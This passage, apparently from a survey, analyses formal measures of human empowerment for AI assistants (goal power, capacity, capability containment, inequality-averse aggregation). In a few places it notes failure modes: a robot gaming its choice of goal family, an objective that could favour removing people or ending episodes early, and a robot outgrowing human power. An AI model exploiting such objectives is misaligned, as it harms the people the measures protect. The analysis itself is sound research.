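| One goal for certain, the other never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ζ = 1, a choice between two coin tosses, which makes four goals attainable with probability 0.5 each, scores the same as a choice between two certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham think the certain choice should score higher, and I5 guarantees that it does. A less attractive consequence of I5 is that, at ζ = 2, a person who always gets tea and can never have coffee scores higher than a person who can get whichever of the two they want with probability 0.7, a ranking that anyone who might want coffee would probably reject.

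Heitzig and Potham argue from symmetry, without offering a proof, that ζ should be 2. If a person can bring about any one of k goals for certain, the score is log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k goals whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They regard these cases as opposites because the person has all the power in the first and nature has all of it in the second. The two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign only when ζ is 2.

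This argument depends on negative scores, which another of Heitzig and Potham's assumptions rules out. Under that assumption, called coverage, every state belongs to at least one goal. The person has therefore always attained something already, so the sum is at least 1 and the score can't be negative. With coverage, the two goals at 0.9 would score 1.39 bits instead of 0.70. Heitzig and Potham do not assume coverage in their one-step examples, and neither does the table above. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it and require that no goal hold at the start, so a person who can attain nothing scores minus infinity.

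### The model of the person

Goal power depends on what the person would do to pursue each goal, so it needs a model of the person's behaviour. This avoids the lottery problem and lets the score reflect what people know. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot will do one of two tasks when a person presses one of two buttons. If the buttons have labels and the person makes no mistakes, goal power is 1 bit. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess, so each task has a capability of 0.5 and goal power at ζ = 2 is −1 bit. The capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the buttons work equally well.

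Goal power also depends on how often the person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu of k options, each of which fulfils a different goal. The person picks the right option with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. Longer menus cover more goals but cause more mistakes, so goal power is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 6 options and scores 1.09 bits. A menu of 20 scores 0.65 bits, only slightly more than the 0.63 bits for a menu of 2.

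A wrong value of β would make the score misleading. At β = 1 the best menu has only two options, so an observer who wrongly assumed a β this low would score a cut from six options to two as a gain in power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise note that their theorems apply to real people only as far as the model of those people is accurate.

The 2025 version of the measure has a built-in model of behaviour, in which people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this model to encourage the robot to make commitments, not for realism. That may be sensible in an objective for a robot, but it makes the score less credible as a description of what a person can do. The 2026 version accepts any model of behaviour and moves an example to an appendix.

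### Who lists the goals?

The goal family has at least as much influence on the score as the behaviour model. Suppose the drinks machine can make coffee in ten strengths. If the family contains only "tea" and "coffee", goal power is 1 bit, and losing either drink lowers it by 1 bit. If each strength of coffee is a separate goal, goal power is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Losing tea then lowers it by only 0.14 bits, while losing coffee reduces it to zero.

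By contrast, dividing goals by something the person doesn't control lowers goal power. Suppose coffee comes in one strength, but the machine picks the cup's colour at random from four. Each combination of coffee and colour then has a capability of 0.25. At ζ = 2, the four together add 0.25 to the sum, whereas "coffee" alone added 1, so goal power falls from 1 bit to 0.32. At ζ = 1 it would stay the same, but I5 rules out that exponent.

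Overlapping goals bring back the problem of luck. Suppose a machine with no buttons always gives tea, and the family of goals contains "tea", "a hot drink", "a drink with caffeine" and "something brown". The person attains all four goals for certain and so has 2 bits of goal power without any choice. The 2025 paper suggests choosing goals so that every course of events fulfils exactly one of them, but the 2026 axioms don't require this.

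Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the goal family can distort the score, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They hope to extract general human goals from language models, which would at least avoid needing data about a particular person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal power can game the choice of its goal family, and they defer discussion of this failure and a possible repair to a companion paper.

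An appendix to the 2026 paper offers a way to do without a separate list. Every state of the world model becomes a goal, at least when the possible courses of events branch like a tree and never rejoin. The score then follows from a recursion over states:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ P(s′ | s)^ζ · 2^I(s′), summed over the next states s′,

where P(s′ | s) is the chance of reaching s′ if the person tries to. This is also quicker to compute, since it needs no sum over goals. But for the drinks machine, ignoring discounting, it gives 1.58 bits before any change, 3.17 after the lamps and 2.32 after soup and hot chocolate. The lamps count again, because each lit lamp is a state.

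The problem of how finely to divide goals becomes a problem of how finely to divide states. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham rejected a similar idea, treating each final state as a goal, partly because refining the world model would make the scores behave badly. In 2026 they listed the world model's level of detail among the things independent critics should examine.

Another option is to weight the goals. If each of the ten strengths of coffee has a weight of one tenth, tea and coffee matter equally again and goal power returns to 1 bit. The 2025 paper tests weights in a model where a robot divides resources between two people, and an equal split remained best whether the weights favoured broad goals or highly specific ones. The 2026 paper suggests taking the weights from the robot's changing beliefs about what the person wants. The more the robot relied on those beliefs, the more it would become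 an ordinary assistant that infers a person's goals and pursues them.

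## When does one set of capabilities contain another?

One capability set contains another when its owner can bring about everything the other's owner can. If Ann can do everything Ben can and also speaks Portuguese, her set contains his. We can therefore compare some capability sets without knowing what their owners want.

Subsumption ranks agents without giving them numbers, but it can't rank every pair. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives the example of one person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. Each can do things the other can't, so neither subsumes the other.

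### Orders and lattices

A ranking with gaps is a partial order if it meets three conditions. Everything ranks at least as high as itself. If A and B each rank at least as high as the other, they are the same thing. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Containment between sets meets all three conditions, as *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) notes.

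Lifting 50 kg subsumes lifting 20 kg, which subsumes lifting 10 kg. Opening a door is unrelated to the lifts. An agent that has an ability also has everything the ability subsumes, so these four abilities allow only eight capability sets: four levels of lifting (nothing, 10, 20 or 50 kg), each with or without the ability to open the door.

These eight sets form a lattice, which *Self-Correlation and Maximum Independence in Finite Relations* (2015) defines as a partial order in which any two elements have a join and a meet. The join is the lowest element that ranks at least as high as both (the least upper bound), and the meet is the highest element that ranks no higher than either (the greatest lower bound). Suppose one agent can lift 50 kg but can't open the door, and another can open the door but lift only 20 kg. The join of their sets is the set of an agent that can lift 50 kg and open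 the door. The meet is the set of an agent that can lift only 20 kg and can't open the door.

Here the join is the union of the two sets, but abilities can also combine. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) treats each capability as a function that turns one state of the world into another, and lets an agent apply several in a row. In one example, the ice cream shop is too far away for Aditi to walk to. When the city provides a bus line, she can walk to the stop, ride to the shop and buy ice cream. If capability sets include all such sequences, the join of two sets also contains every sequence that mixes abilities from both, so it can be much larger than their union.

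### Lift or door?

Suppose an agent that can lift 20 kg is about to gain the ability either to lift 50 kg or to open the door. Either gain would give it a set of abilities that subsumes its present one, but neither new set would subsume the other. Choosing between them requires a score, and order theory suggests several. One is the number of abilities the agent has. Another is the number of unsubsumed abilities, those that no other ability of the agent subsumes. A third is the length of the longest chain, a series of abilities in which each subsumes the one before.

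| | All abilities | Unsubsumed abilities | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts 20 kg | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gains the 50 kg lift | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gains the door | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first score treats the gains equally, the second favours the door and the third favours the lift. The first and third also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. If the list included lifts of 30 and 40 kg, the 50 kg lift would add three instead of one to each of these scores. But neither gain would subsume the other on either list.

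Counting only unsubsumed abilities has a worse defect, which is that an agent's score can fall when it gains an ability. Suppose an agent that can lift 20 kg and open a door learns to carry a 20 kg crate through the door, opening it on the way. The new ability subsumes the other two, so the score drops from 2 to 1, although the agent has lost no abilities.

### Noisy actions

When actions are unreliable, an agent controls only the probabilities of the outcomes. On the noisy drinks machine, one button gives tea with probability 0.9 and the other gives it with probability 0.1. By randomising between the buttons, an agent can produce any probability of tea from 0.1 to 0.9, so its capability set is this whole range. In general, the capability set contains every distribution of outcomes that the agent can produce, including by randomising. This set is the convex hull of the distributions that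 the individual actions produce.

A third button that gave tea or coffee with equal probability would add nothing, because the agent can already toss a coin to decide which button to press. With reliable buttons, the agent can set the probability of getting tea anywhere from 0 to 1, so the reliable machine's capabilities contain the noisy machine's.

*On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) studies the same relation for communication channels. One channel can imitate another by randomising over its own inputs exactly when its convex hull contains the other's. Nasser was motivated by the case of an engineer who has a good decoder for one channel and wants to reuse it on others. On any channel that can imitate the first, the decoder's lowest achievable error rate is no higher than on the first.

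Nasser also defines the "input-rank" of a channel as the number of corners of its convex hull. This is the noisy counterpart of counting unsubsumed abilities, and it has the same defect. A machine with four unreliable buttons for three drinks can have an input-rank of 4, while a machine that reliably delivers any of the three drinks has an input-rank of 3, even though it can imitate the first machine perfectly.

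For a fixed list of outcomes, these capability sets form a lattice too. The join of two sets contains all mixtures of their members, and the meet is their overlap. If one machine always gives tea and another always gives coffee, their sets don't overlap, so the lattice has to include an empty set.

### The containment theorem

A utility function u gives each outcome s a number. An agent with capability set K can obtain at most

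max Σ p(s) u(s), over all distributions p in K,

where the sum runs over the outcomes. Let K and L be the capability sets of two agents, each with finitely many actions. The containment theorem states that K contains L exactly when K's owner does at least as well as L's owner under every utility function.

One direction is immediate, because if K contains L, K's owner can copy whatever L's owner would do. For the other direction, suppose K does not contain L. Then L includes some distribution q outside K, and we can construct a utility function under which L's owner does better.

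1. Let p* be the point of K closest to q. There is one, because K is closed and bounded.
2. Set u(s) = q(s) − p*(s), so that an outcome has positive utility if it is likelier under q than under p*.
3. No distribution in K has a higher expected utility than p*. If some p did, the direction from p* to p would make an acute angle with the direction from p* to q, and a small step from p* towards p would lead closer to q. Since K is convex, that step stays inside K, which contradicts the choice of p*.
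4. The expected utility of q exceeds that of p* by Σ (q(s) − p*(s))², which is positive. So L's owner does better than K's owner under u.

The distributions with the same expected utility as p* form a hyperplane, a flat surface with K on one side and q on the other. If K is the set of distributions the noisy drinks machine can produce and q is certain tea, then p*, the point in K closest to q, gives tea with probability 0.9. So u is 0.1 for tea and −0.1 for coffee. Certain tea has expected utility 0.1, while the machine's owner can get at most 0.08.

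Nasser proves a version in which the player first sees a symbol that affects the payoff, and uses the minimax theorem instead of a hyperplane argument.

The theorem requires the comparison to hold for every utility function, and checking every yes-or-no goal is not enough. Suppose the first machine has two buttons, one that always gives tea and another that gives coffee a quarter of the time and soup otherwise. The second machine has a single button that gives tea half the time, coffee a quarter of the time and soup a quarter of the time. For each of the goals "tea", "coffee", "soup", "not tea", "not coffee" and "not soup", the first machine offers at least as good a chance as the second. But a person who values coffee at 2, tea at 0 and soup at −1 gets 0.25 on average from the second machine and at most 0 from the first. The first machine therefore doesn't subsume the second, even though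 it gives a rational agent at least as much goal power for any family of yes-or-no goals.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* extends the comparison to agents that act over a long time. It describes each policy by the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. State x is at least as powerful as state x′ if the agent can achieve from x every set of shares that it can achieve from x′. Equivalently, the agent's best discounted utility is at least as high from x as from x′ under every utility function.

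Taken literally, this definition can never rank two different states of the same world. Under a utility function that rewards only being in x′, an agent that starts in x′ always does better, because an agent that starts anywhere else waits at least one step for its first reward. The definition can compare one state before and after a change, such as the same room with and without a key. It could also compare different states if someone chose which features of what happens to record and left out the rest.

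### Which measures respect containment?

A measure is monotone if it never falls when a capability set grows. Capacity empowerment and goal power are both monotone for one rational agent and one step.

For capacity, the proof can use Ji, Levine and colleagues' result that capacity is the radius of the smallest ball containing the capability set. Any ball that contains the larger set also contains the smaller one, so the smaller set cannot have a larger capacity.

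Goal power doesn't fall when the capability set grows, though it may stay the same, as it does when the drinks machine gains six lamps that match no goal. If a utility function is 1 when a goal holds and 0 otherwise, a rational agent's best expected utility is its chance of attaining the goal. By the easy half of the containment theorem, a larger capability set doesn't lower this chance for any goal. Goal power increases with each of these chances, as one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires.

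The argument also covers longer horizons if we treat each complete policy as a single action and each possible course of events as a single outcome. Dropping the assumption that the agent is rational makes more difference, because goal power depends on modelled behaviour that doesn't have to be optimal, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues emphasise. For the error-prone person in Heitzig and Potham's model, adding options can therefore reduce goal power, even though the person could still choose any of the original ones.

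Effective empowerment isn't monotone either. If an agent that chose evenly between tea and coffee gets a soup button and from then on presses only that button, its effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero.

With several agents, one agent's gain may be another's loss. In an example by Parikh, Sona offers to sell Ravi her car for $600. She paid $500 for it, and it is worth $900 to him, so she would gain $100 from the sale and he would gain $300. Then Ravi acquires a gun and can threaten her to get the car for free. He now stands to gain $900. Sona loses $500 if she gives in and the equivalent of $1,000 if she refuses. She has the same choices as before, to hand over the car or keep it, but she can no longer ensure that she keeps it safely.

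*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* deals with this by comparing situations according to what a person can guarantee under every utility function, whatever the other party does. By this standard Sona has lost power even if Ravi never uses the gun, because the amount she can guarantee herself has fallen from $0 to −$500. The paper applies the comparison to a person who follows an AI adviser some fraction of the time. As that fraction rises, the guaranteed value stays the same or falls for every utility function, so no monotone measure of what the person can guarantee increases. The proof assumes that the adviser could recommend anything the person might have done anyway, and that the advice doesn't affect the person's choice when they don't follow it.

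### Counting options as freedom

Economists had a similar problem when they tried to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, propose three axioms, which Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, restates as follows:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
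- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Any reflexive and transitive ranking that satisfies these axioms must rank sets by the number of options they contain. For example, {tea} and {soup} are equal by the first axiom, and adding coffee to both makes {tea, coffee} equal to {soup, coffee}. Replacing options one at a time in this way can turn any set into any other of the same size without changing its rank. The second and third axioms together imply that a larger set always ranks higher.

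Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options a "naive principle". Capacity empowerment also ranks states by counting options when the world is deterministic, so objections to their axioms apply to it as well.

The first axiom implies that a machine that gives only tea offers as much freedom as one that gives only dishwater. Ryan distinguishes the extent of freedom from its value, and a defender could accept this ranking as a claim about extent alone. The third axiom is harder to defend. The first axiom ranks being able only to lift 10 kg equal to being able only to open a door, so the third implies that the two are still equal after we add the ability to lift 50 kg to each. But an agent that can lift 50 kg benefits from also being able to open a door and gains nothing from being able to lift 10 kg.

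Later rankings were designed to correct for this. Ryan describes one by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert in which options are points in space, and a new option adds range only if it lies outside the convex hull of the existing ones. A thermostat with settings of 18 and 22 degrees would gain no range from a setting of 20. Ryan remarks that the axioms for this ranking are less basic than one might like. One of them is simply that a point inside the hull adds nothing.

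In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu suggested sorting options into groups whose members are all similar to one another and, roughly, counting the groups. This would keep ten strengths of coffee from counting as ten options, but someone has to decide which strengths are similar. If only neighbouring strengths are similar, a group can hold at most two, so the ten form at least five groups.

In 1979, David Kreps asked how a person would rank menus before choosing from them. Ryan reports Kreps's theorem for the simplest case. Suppose a ranking is complete and transitive, and that combining a menu with one that ranks no higher always gives a menu exactly as good as the first. Then the person must rank each menu by its best option, according to some fixed order of preference. Someone who is sure to want tea is indifferent between {tea} and {tea, coffee}. The longest-chain score for the lifting agent works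 this way too, since it depends only on the agent's most advanced ability.

A preference for flexibility appears when people don't know what they will want. In Kreps's more general model, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ max U(x, t), summed over possible future tastes t,

where the maximum is over the options x in A. An extra option then has value if it would be the best one under some possible taste. POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes. Kreps infers the tastes from how the person ranks menus, whereas the user of POWER has to supply a distribution of rewards.

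### Blackwell's order

What an agent can bring about also depends on what it can see, as with the light switch whose wiring differs from room to room. In 1953, David Blackwell studied how to rank sources of information. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) explain in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that one source is more informative than another if its user can do at least as well in every decision problem, whatever the prior probabilities, available actions and rewards. Blackwell's theorem states that this is true exactly when one can imitate the second source by adding noise to the output of the first.

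The containment theorem is a counterpart for actions. An agent imitates another's actions by randomising before the noisy process, whereas the user of an instrument adds noise after it.

As with yes-or-no goals, comparing two instruments only on decisions between two options is not enough to establish that one is more informative. In a case adapted from a numerical example by Bertschinger and Rauh, one of three boxes contains a bomb, and the agent must open a box. The first instrument identifies the dangerous box half the time and otherwise shows nothing. The second always indicates one of the two safe boxes. For any decision between two options, the first instrument is at least as good as the second. But when the agent can choose from all three boxes, it is always safe with the second instrument, while with the first it has to guess half the time.

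The orders also differ in structure. The capability sets formed a lattice, but Bertschinger and Rauh prove that Blackwell's order forms one only if the world has at most two possible states. With three states, two dials give a counterexample. The first dial shows the number of the true state with probability 1/3 and the next number with probability 2/3, where 1 follows 3. The second shows the true number with probability 2/3 and the next with probability 1/3.

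The two dials have no meet, which would be an instrument that provides everything they have in common and nothing more. One can turn an instrument into a yes-or-no test by choosing, for each reading, the probability of answering yes. Each test has a probability of yes in each of the three states, and these three numbers are the coordinates of a point in a cube. The points for all of an instrument's tests fill a solid, and every flat face of that solid looks the same after a half turn. The meet's solid would have to be exactly the overlap of the two dials' solids. But that overlap has triangular faces, which don't look the same after a half turn, so no instrument corresponds to it. By a related argument, some pairs of instruments have no join.

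A score that relies on joins and meets therefore can't be extended to every difference in what agents see.

### Incomparable pairs

When a change only adds capabilities, two monotone measures can't move in opposite directions, though either may stay the same. Agents with different monotone measures could therefore treat such changes as points of agreement. But for any incomparable pair of capability sets, the containment theorem guarantees that some monotone measures rank the two sets differently. This is because one utility function favours the first set and another favours the second, and the best value attainable under a fixed utility function is a monotone measure.

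The two changes to the drinks machine each produce a machine that subsumes the original. Neither new machine subsumes the other, because only one can light a lamp and only the other can deliver soup. Capacity empowerment is higher for the machine with lamps, and goal power is higher for the one with soup. Both rankings are consistent with subsumption.

Whether two sets of capabilities are comparable can depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the agent can also walk away, and only the drink it ends up with counts. Lighting a lamp is then the same outcome as walking away, so the six lamps add nothing, and the machine with soup and hot chocolate subsumes the one with lamps. Containment doesn't require a list of goals, but choosing what counts as an outcome requires some of the same judgement.

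In practice, most pairs of capability sets are likely to be incomparable. Suppose two agents each have a one-half chance of being able to reach each of ten outcomes, independently. The chance that one agent's set contains the other's is 2 × (3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty outcomes it is about 0.6%. A small loss can also make two sets incomparable. If the drinks machine gained a hundred new drinks but its tea button began to fail once in a thousand presses, and there was no other way to get tea as reliably, the new machine would not subsume the old one.

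## How is the empowerment of a population measured?

The measures described so far score one agent at a time, but an assistant in a shared house affects several people at once. "Population empowerment" doesn't seem to be an established name for a measure, and the closest term in the literature, "joint empowerment", has two meanings. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, it is the sum of two people's individual scores. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) treats the group as a single agent and uses the term for the channel capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state.

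### Two people and a table

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose whether to lift their end of a table, which rises only if both lift. Together they control whether it rises, so the group's capacity is 1 bit. Each person's own capacity depends on what the other does.

| What each person's partner does | Each person's capacity | Sum | Group's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lifts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lifts half the time | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |
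| Always lifts | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Van der Heiden and colleagues note that the group's capacity is an upper bound on each member's own. It is not an upper bound on the sum of the members' capacities. If each person's partner always lifts, either person can keep the table on the floor by refusing, so the sum counts control over one table twice. The measures in the other rows treat a partner's behaviour as fixed or as noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also scores agents separately and treats the others' actions as noise.

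Goal power produces the same gap. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's capabilities by averaging over the goals that everyone else might have. If Ben is equally likely to want the table up or down, Ann can keep it down for certain and raise it half the time, which gives her 0.32 bits with an exponent of 2. If the pair pursued a shared goal, they would have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define collective power for every group of people and base the population's score on all of them, but they don't develop the idea. The number of groups roughly doubles with each new person, so thirty people form more than a billion groups.

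A group score also doesn't show who makes the decisions. If Ben always does what Ann tells him, the pair still has a capacity of 1 bit, though only Ann's wishes affect the table. Ann's goal power is 1 bit and Ben's is −1, because he gets each outcome half the time whatever he wants. Group capacity therefore makes more sense for a team with one aim, such as the cooperating agents that van der Heiden and colleagues trained with a shared reward. For people with different aims, combining individual scores is more informative.

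### The sum, the minimum and a compromise

The simplest way to combine scores is to add them up. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports testing the sum in 106 simulated layouts where an assistant that maximised only its user's empowerment had reduced a bystander's. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. A sum gives the bystander no special protection, because a large enough gain for the user outweighs any loss to the bystander.

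At the other extreme, the minimum is the score of the least empowered person, so it doesn't change if everyone else gains a million options.

Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate between the two:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h(s)), summed over the people h,

where I_h is a person's goal power and ξ, which is positive, sets the aversion to inequality. Each person contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξ I_h), which shrinks towards zero as that person's power grows. At ξ = 1 the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/1024 for someone with 10 bits.

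| | Sum | Minimum | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with 1 bit each | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One person with 0 bits, one with 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.0014 |

If both members of a pair have 1 bit, the penalties add up to 1, and P is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If one has 0 bits and the other has 10, the penalties add up to slightly more than 1, so P is slightly negative. The sum of the two members' bits is 8 bits higher for the unequal pair, while P is slightly lower.

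For a population of fixed size, P ranks states almost the same way as the sum when ξ is close to zero, and almost the same way as the minimum when ξ is very large. At ξ = 0.1, for instance, the unequal pair scores higher (−0.58) than the equal pair (−0.90).

### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive P from nine axioms. The sum and the minimum each violate some of them.

| Axiom | Requirement | Sum | Minimum |
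|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Only people's individual scores matter | Yes | Yes |
| P1 | It doesn't matter who has which score | Yes | Yes |
| P2 | P is continuous and rises with every person's score | Yes | No |
| P3 | A person with equal power in two states doesn't affect their order | Yes | No |
| P4 | Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | No | Yes |
| P5 | Multiplying everyone's capabilities by the same factor leaves the order of states unchanged | Yes | Yes |
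| P6 | Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, if it doesn't reverse their positions | No | No |
| P7 | For two equally powerful people, some losses to one are too large for any gain to the other to offset | No | Yes |
| P8 | For a single person, scores in independent games add up | Yes | Yes |

The minimum violates P6 because a transfer between two people who are both better off than a third doesn't change it.

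The derivation starts with the same theorem by Debreu that gave goal power its form. P0 through P3 together imply that P = F(Σ f(I_h)) for some increasing functions F and f. P4 makes F and f the same for any number of people and makes f level off as power grows.

Because goal power is a logarithm, multiplying all capabilities by the same factor changes everyone's goal power by the same number of bits. For example, if everyone's capabilities halve and the exponent is 2, each person loses 2 bits. Only three kinds of function f preserve the order of states under every such shift, as P5 requires: a straight line, a rising exponential 2^(ξI), and −2^(−ξI), which rises ever more slowly towards zero.

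Heitzig and Potham use either P6 or P7 to choose the last of these. Inequality doesn't affect the measure if f is a straight line and raises it if f is a rising exponential, so both violate P6. Both also grow without limit, which violates P7. But P4 already excludes them, because it requires f to level off. So P0 to P5 are enough to determine that last form, and P6 and P7 follow from it. Anyone who wants less aversion to inequality than this form allows has to give up one of the earlier axioms, most plausibly P4. P8 supplies the logarithm outside the sum.

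P5 conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's coverage assumption, under which each person always has a goal with a capability of 1. Under this assumption, a person's capabilities in one state can never all be a fraction of what they are in another, so P5 never applies. The derivation works only without the coverage assumption.

### Losses that gains cannot offset

Each penalty can fall only to zero, which limits how much a person's gains can improve P. Heitzig and Potham derive a corollary about a person who drops from 1 bit to 0, losing their last choice between two goals. If k other people start with 1 bit each, and k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no increase in the others' power can make up for the loss.

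This follows from adding up the penalties. Before the change, k + 1 people have 1 bit each, and their penalties total (k + 1)/2^ξ, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits contributes a penalty of 1 alone and the others add a little more, so the total rises and P falls. One person's loss of their only bit therefore outweighs any gains by one other person at ξ = 1, by three others at ξ = 2, and by seven others at ξ = 3. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 for this reason.

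This could be criticized as too strict. At ξ = 1, one person's loss of their last choice, even if it were only between tea and coffee, would outweigh a million new options for someone else who started with two. Heitzig and Potham accept that such aversion to inequality may look extreme, but reply that the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it. In social choice theory, this is roughly the idea that everyone should have the final say over something, however much others would gain by overriding them.

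That reply justifies a stronger protection than the formula provides. At ξ = 1, three people with 1 bit each have penalties of 1.5 in total. If one of them drops to 0 bits while the other two go from two attainable goals to five, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so P rises. Gains to just two people can therefore outweigh one person's loss, which is weak protection for a right. To protect one person from this loss against gains to the other 8 billion people in the world, ξ would have to be about 33. Rights also usually concern particular matters, such as one's body or home, whereas a bit of goal power can come from any two goals.

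The margin can also be tiny. Heitzig and Potham's robot maximises only softly. If two actions differ in score by d bits, it is 2^(βd) times as likely to take the better one. With β = 5, the value they used in a 2025 simulation, a robot making a single choice between the two pairs in the earlier table would pick the equal pair 50.1% of the time at ξ = 1 and 97% at ξ = 2 (with the two further parameters below set to 1).

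The trade-offs are less severe for people with many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has many is acceptable if another person with the same number gains two, or if a person with twice as many gains five.

### Time and uncertainty

P describes a single moment. To compare whole futures, Heitzig and Potham first combine the values of P along each possible course of events and then combine the possible courses:

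T = −log₂ Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)), summed over the moments u from the present t onwards,

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)], averaged over the possible courses of events.

The axioms for T largely repeat those for P. The main additions are that having power earlier is better than having it later, and that putting the same moment at the start of two futures doesn't change their ranking. Heitzig and Potham choose a formula with positive η because it penalises swings in power. They list two other kinds of formula as satisfying the axioms, including a plain discounted sum of P, but the axioms allow only positive η. One axiom requires that an extra final moment of unlimited power change nothing, and such a moment would make a plain sum infinite. The axioms for uncertainty contain no such requirement, so they leave open whether to choose a positive ρ, which penalises risk.

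Suppose two people can choose between two plans for two days. They can take turns, so that one has 1 bit and the other has 2 bits on the first day and they swap on the second, or they can both have 1 bit on the first day and 2 bits on the second. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wanted the turn-taking plan to rank higher. With ξ = 1 and no discounting, the plans tie at η = 1, and the turn-taking plan ranks higher only if η > 1. The 2025 version required η > 1, but the 2026 axioms allow any positive η.

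Both versions score taking turns the same as a permanent inequality in which one person has 2 bits on both days, because P is the same each day in both cases. An appendix by Heitzig and Potham instead combines each person's power over time before combining people. With ξ = 2 and the other parameters at 1, taking turns then ranks above the permanent inequality. They nevertheless combine people first, partly because this gives a measure of present power that is comparable between generations, and partly because economists who study growth and climate usually do the same.

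If a coin toss decides whether T is 0 or 2 bits, the gamble is as good as a certain 0.68 bits at ρ = 1 and a certain 0.46 bits at ρ = 2. Setting ρ to 1 is practical because a computer can then calculate L one step at a time.

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| γ_h | Goals that take a person longer to attain count for more |
| ζ | Reliable attainment counts for more |
| ξ | The least empowered people get more protection |
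| γ_r | Future power counts for more |
| η | Swings in the population's power over time cost more |
| ρ | Uncertainty about the future costs more |

### Who belongs to the population?

Adding a person affects each aggregate differently. If a third person joins two others and each has 1 bit of empowerment, the sum rises from 2 to 3 bits, the minimum stays at 1 bit, and P at ξ = 1 falls from 0 to −0.58.

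P falls whenever anyone with finite power joins the population, because each member adds a penalty, and it rises when such a person leaves. Killing someone could therefore raise P if the dead no longer counted as members. Keeping the dead on the list with 0 bits would prevent this for any victim who had more than 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed list of people and expect problems of population ethics in very large settings.

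Averaging the penalties instead of adding them would avoid the problem. A newcomer with 1 bit would then leave the score of a population of people with 1 bit unchanged. But adding someone with unlimited power would raise the score, which violates P4. Adding up people's bits has the opposite problem, because a thousand people with 0.02 bits each total 20 bits, more than the 18 bits of two people with 9 each. This resembles the "repugnant conclusion" that the philosopher Derek Parfit drew from adding up welfare.

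Extra moments lower T just as extra people lower P. If P stays at 0 and γ_r is 0.99, a future with one moment scores 0 and a future with two scores −0.99. Such an objective therefore rewards ending the game early, unless the model keeps counting the final state. Heitzig and Potham's example of a robot with a destroy button avoids this problem because the state in which the robot is destroyed repeats forever.

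The population also contains only humans, so the robot's own power doesn't enter P. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that shares all its research findings, some of which only the robot can understand. The robot may gain more power than the people it informs, though Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if human power rises too. Adding the robot to the population wouldn't restrain it, because P gives almost no weight to changes in the power of very powerful members.

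### Can bits be compared between people?

All these aggregates rest on the assumption that a bit of empowerment for Ann is comparable to a bit for Ben. Heitzig and Potham aimed for comparability when they designed their 2025 measure. It expresses capabilities as probabilities, so nobody can dominate the total by having unusually intense desires. Ann's chance of getting coffee is therefore comparable to Ben's, but one of them may still have more goals than the other.

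Suppose Ann and Ben each have the drinks machine with tea and ten strengths of coffee. If Ann's goal family lists the strengths separately and Ben's does not, she scores 3.46 bits and he scores 1, although they can do exactly the same things. At ξ = 1 his penalty is 5.5 times hers, so a robot that maximised P would give his needs priority.

How much this matters depends on the aggregate. Listing every one of Ann's goals twice adds 1 bit to her score in every state. The sum still ranks the states of a fixed population as before, because every state gains the same bit. With P at ξ = 1, the duplication halves her penalty, which shifts priority towards everyone else. With the minimum, she may no longer have the lowest score, which is the only one that counts. The sum requires only that gains and losses be comparable between people, whereas P and the minimum also require everyone's scores to have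 a common zero.

Capacity empowerment doesn't use goal families, but it has the same difficulty with sensors. At the machine with tea, coffee and six coloured lamps, a person who sees all the colours has 3 bits of empowerment, while someone who can't tell the lamps apart has 1.58, because all six produce the same reading.

Giving everyone the same goal family would remove the duplicates. But it would also give Ann credit for ten strengths of coffee even if she never drinks it, so her score could be high while she lacks the things she cares about.

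## Can one measure be derived from another?

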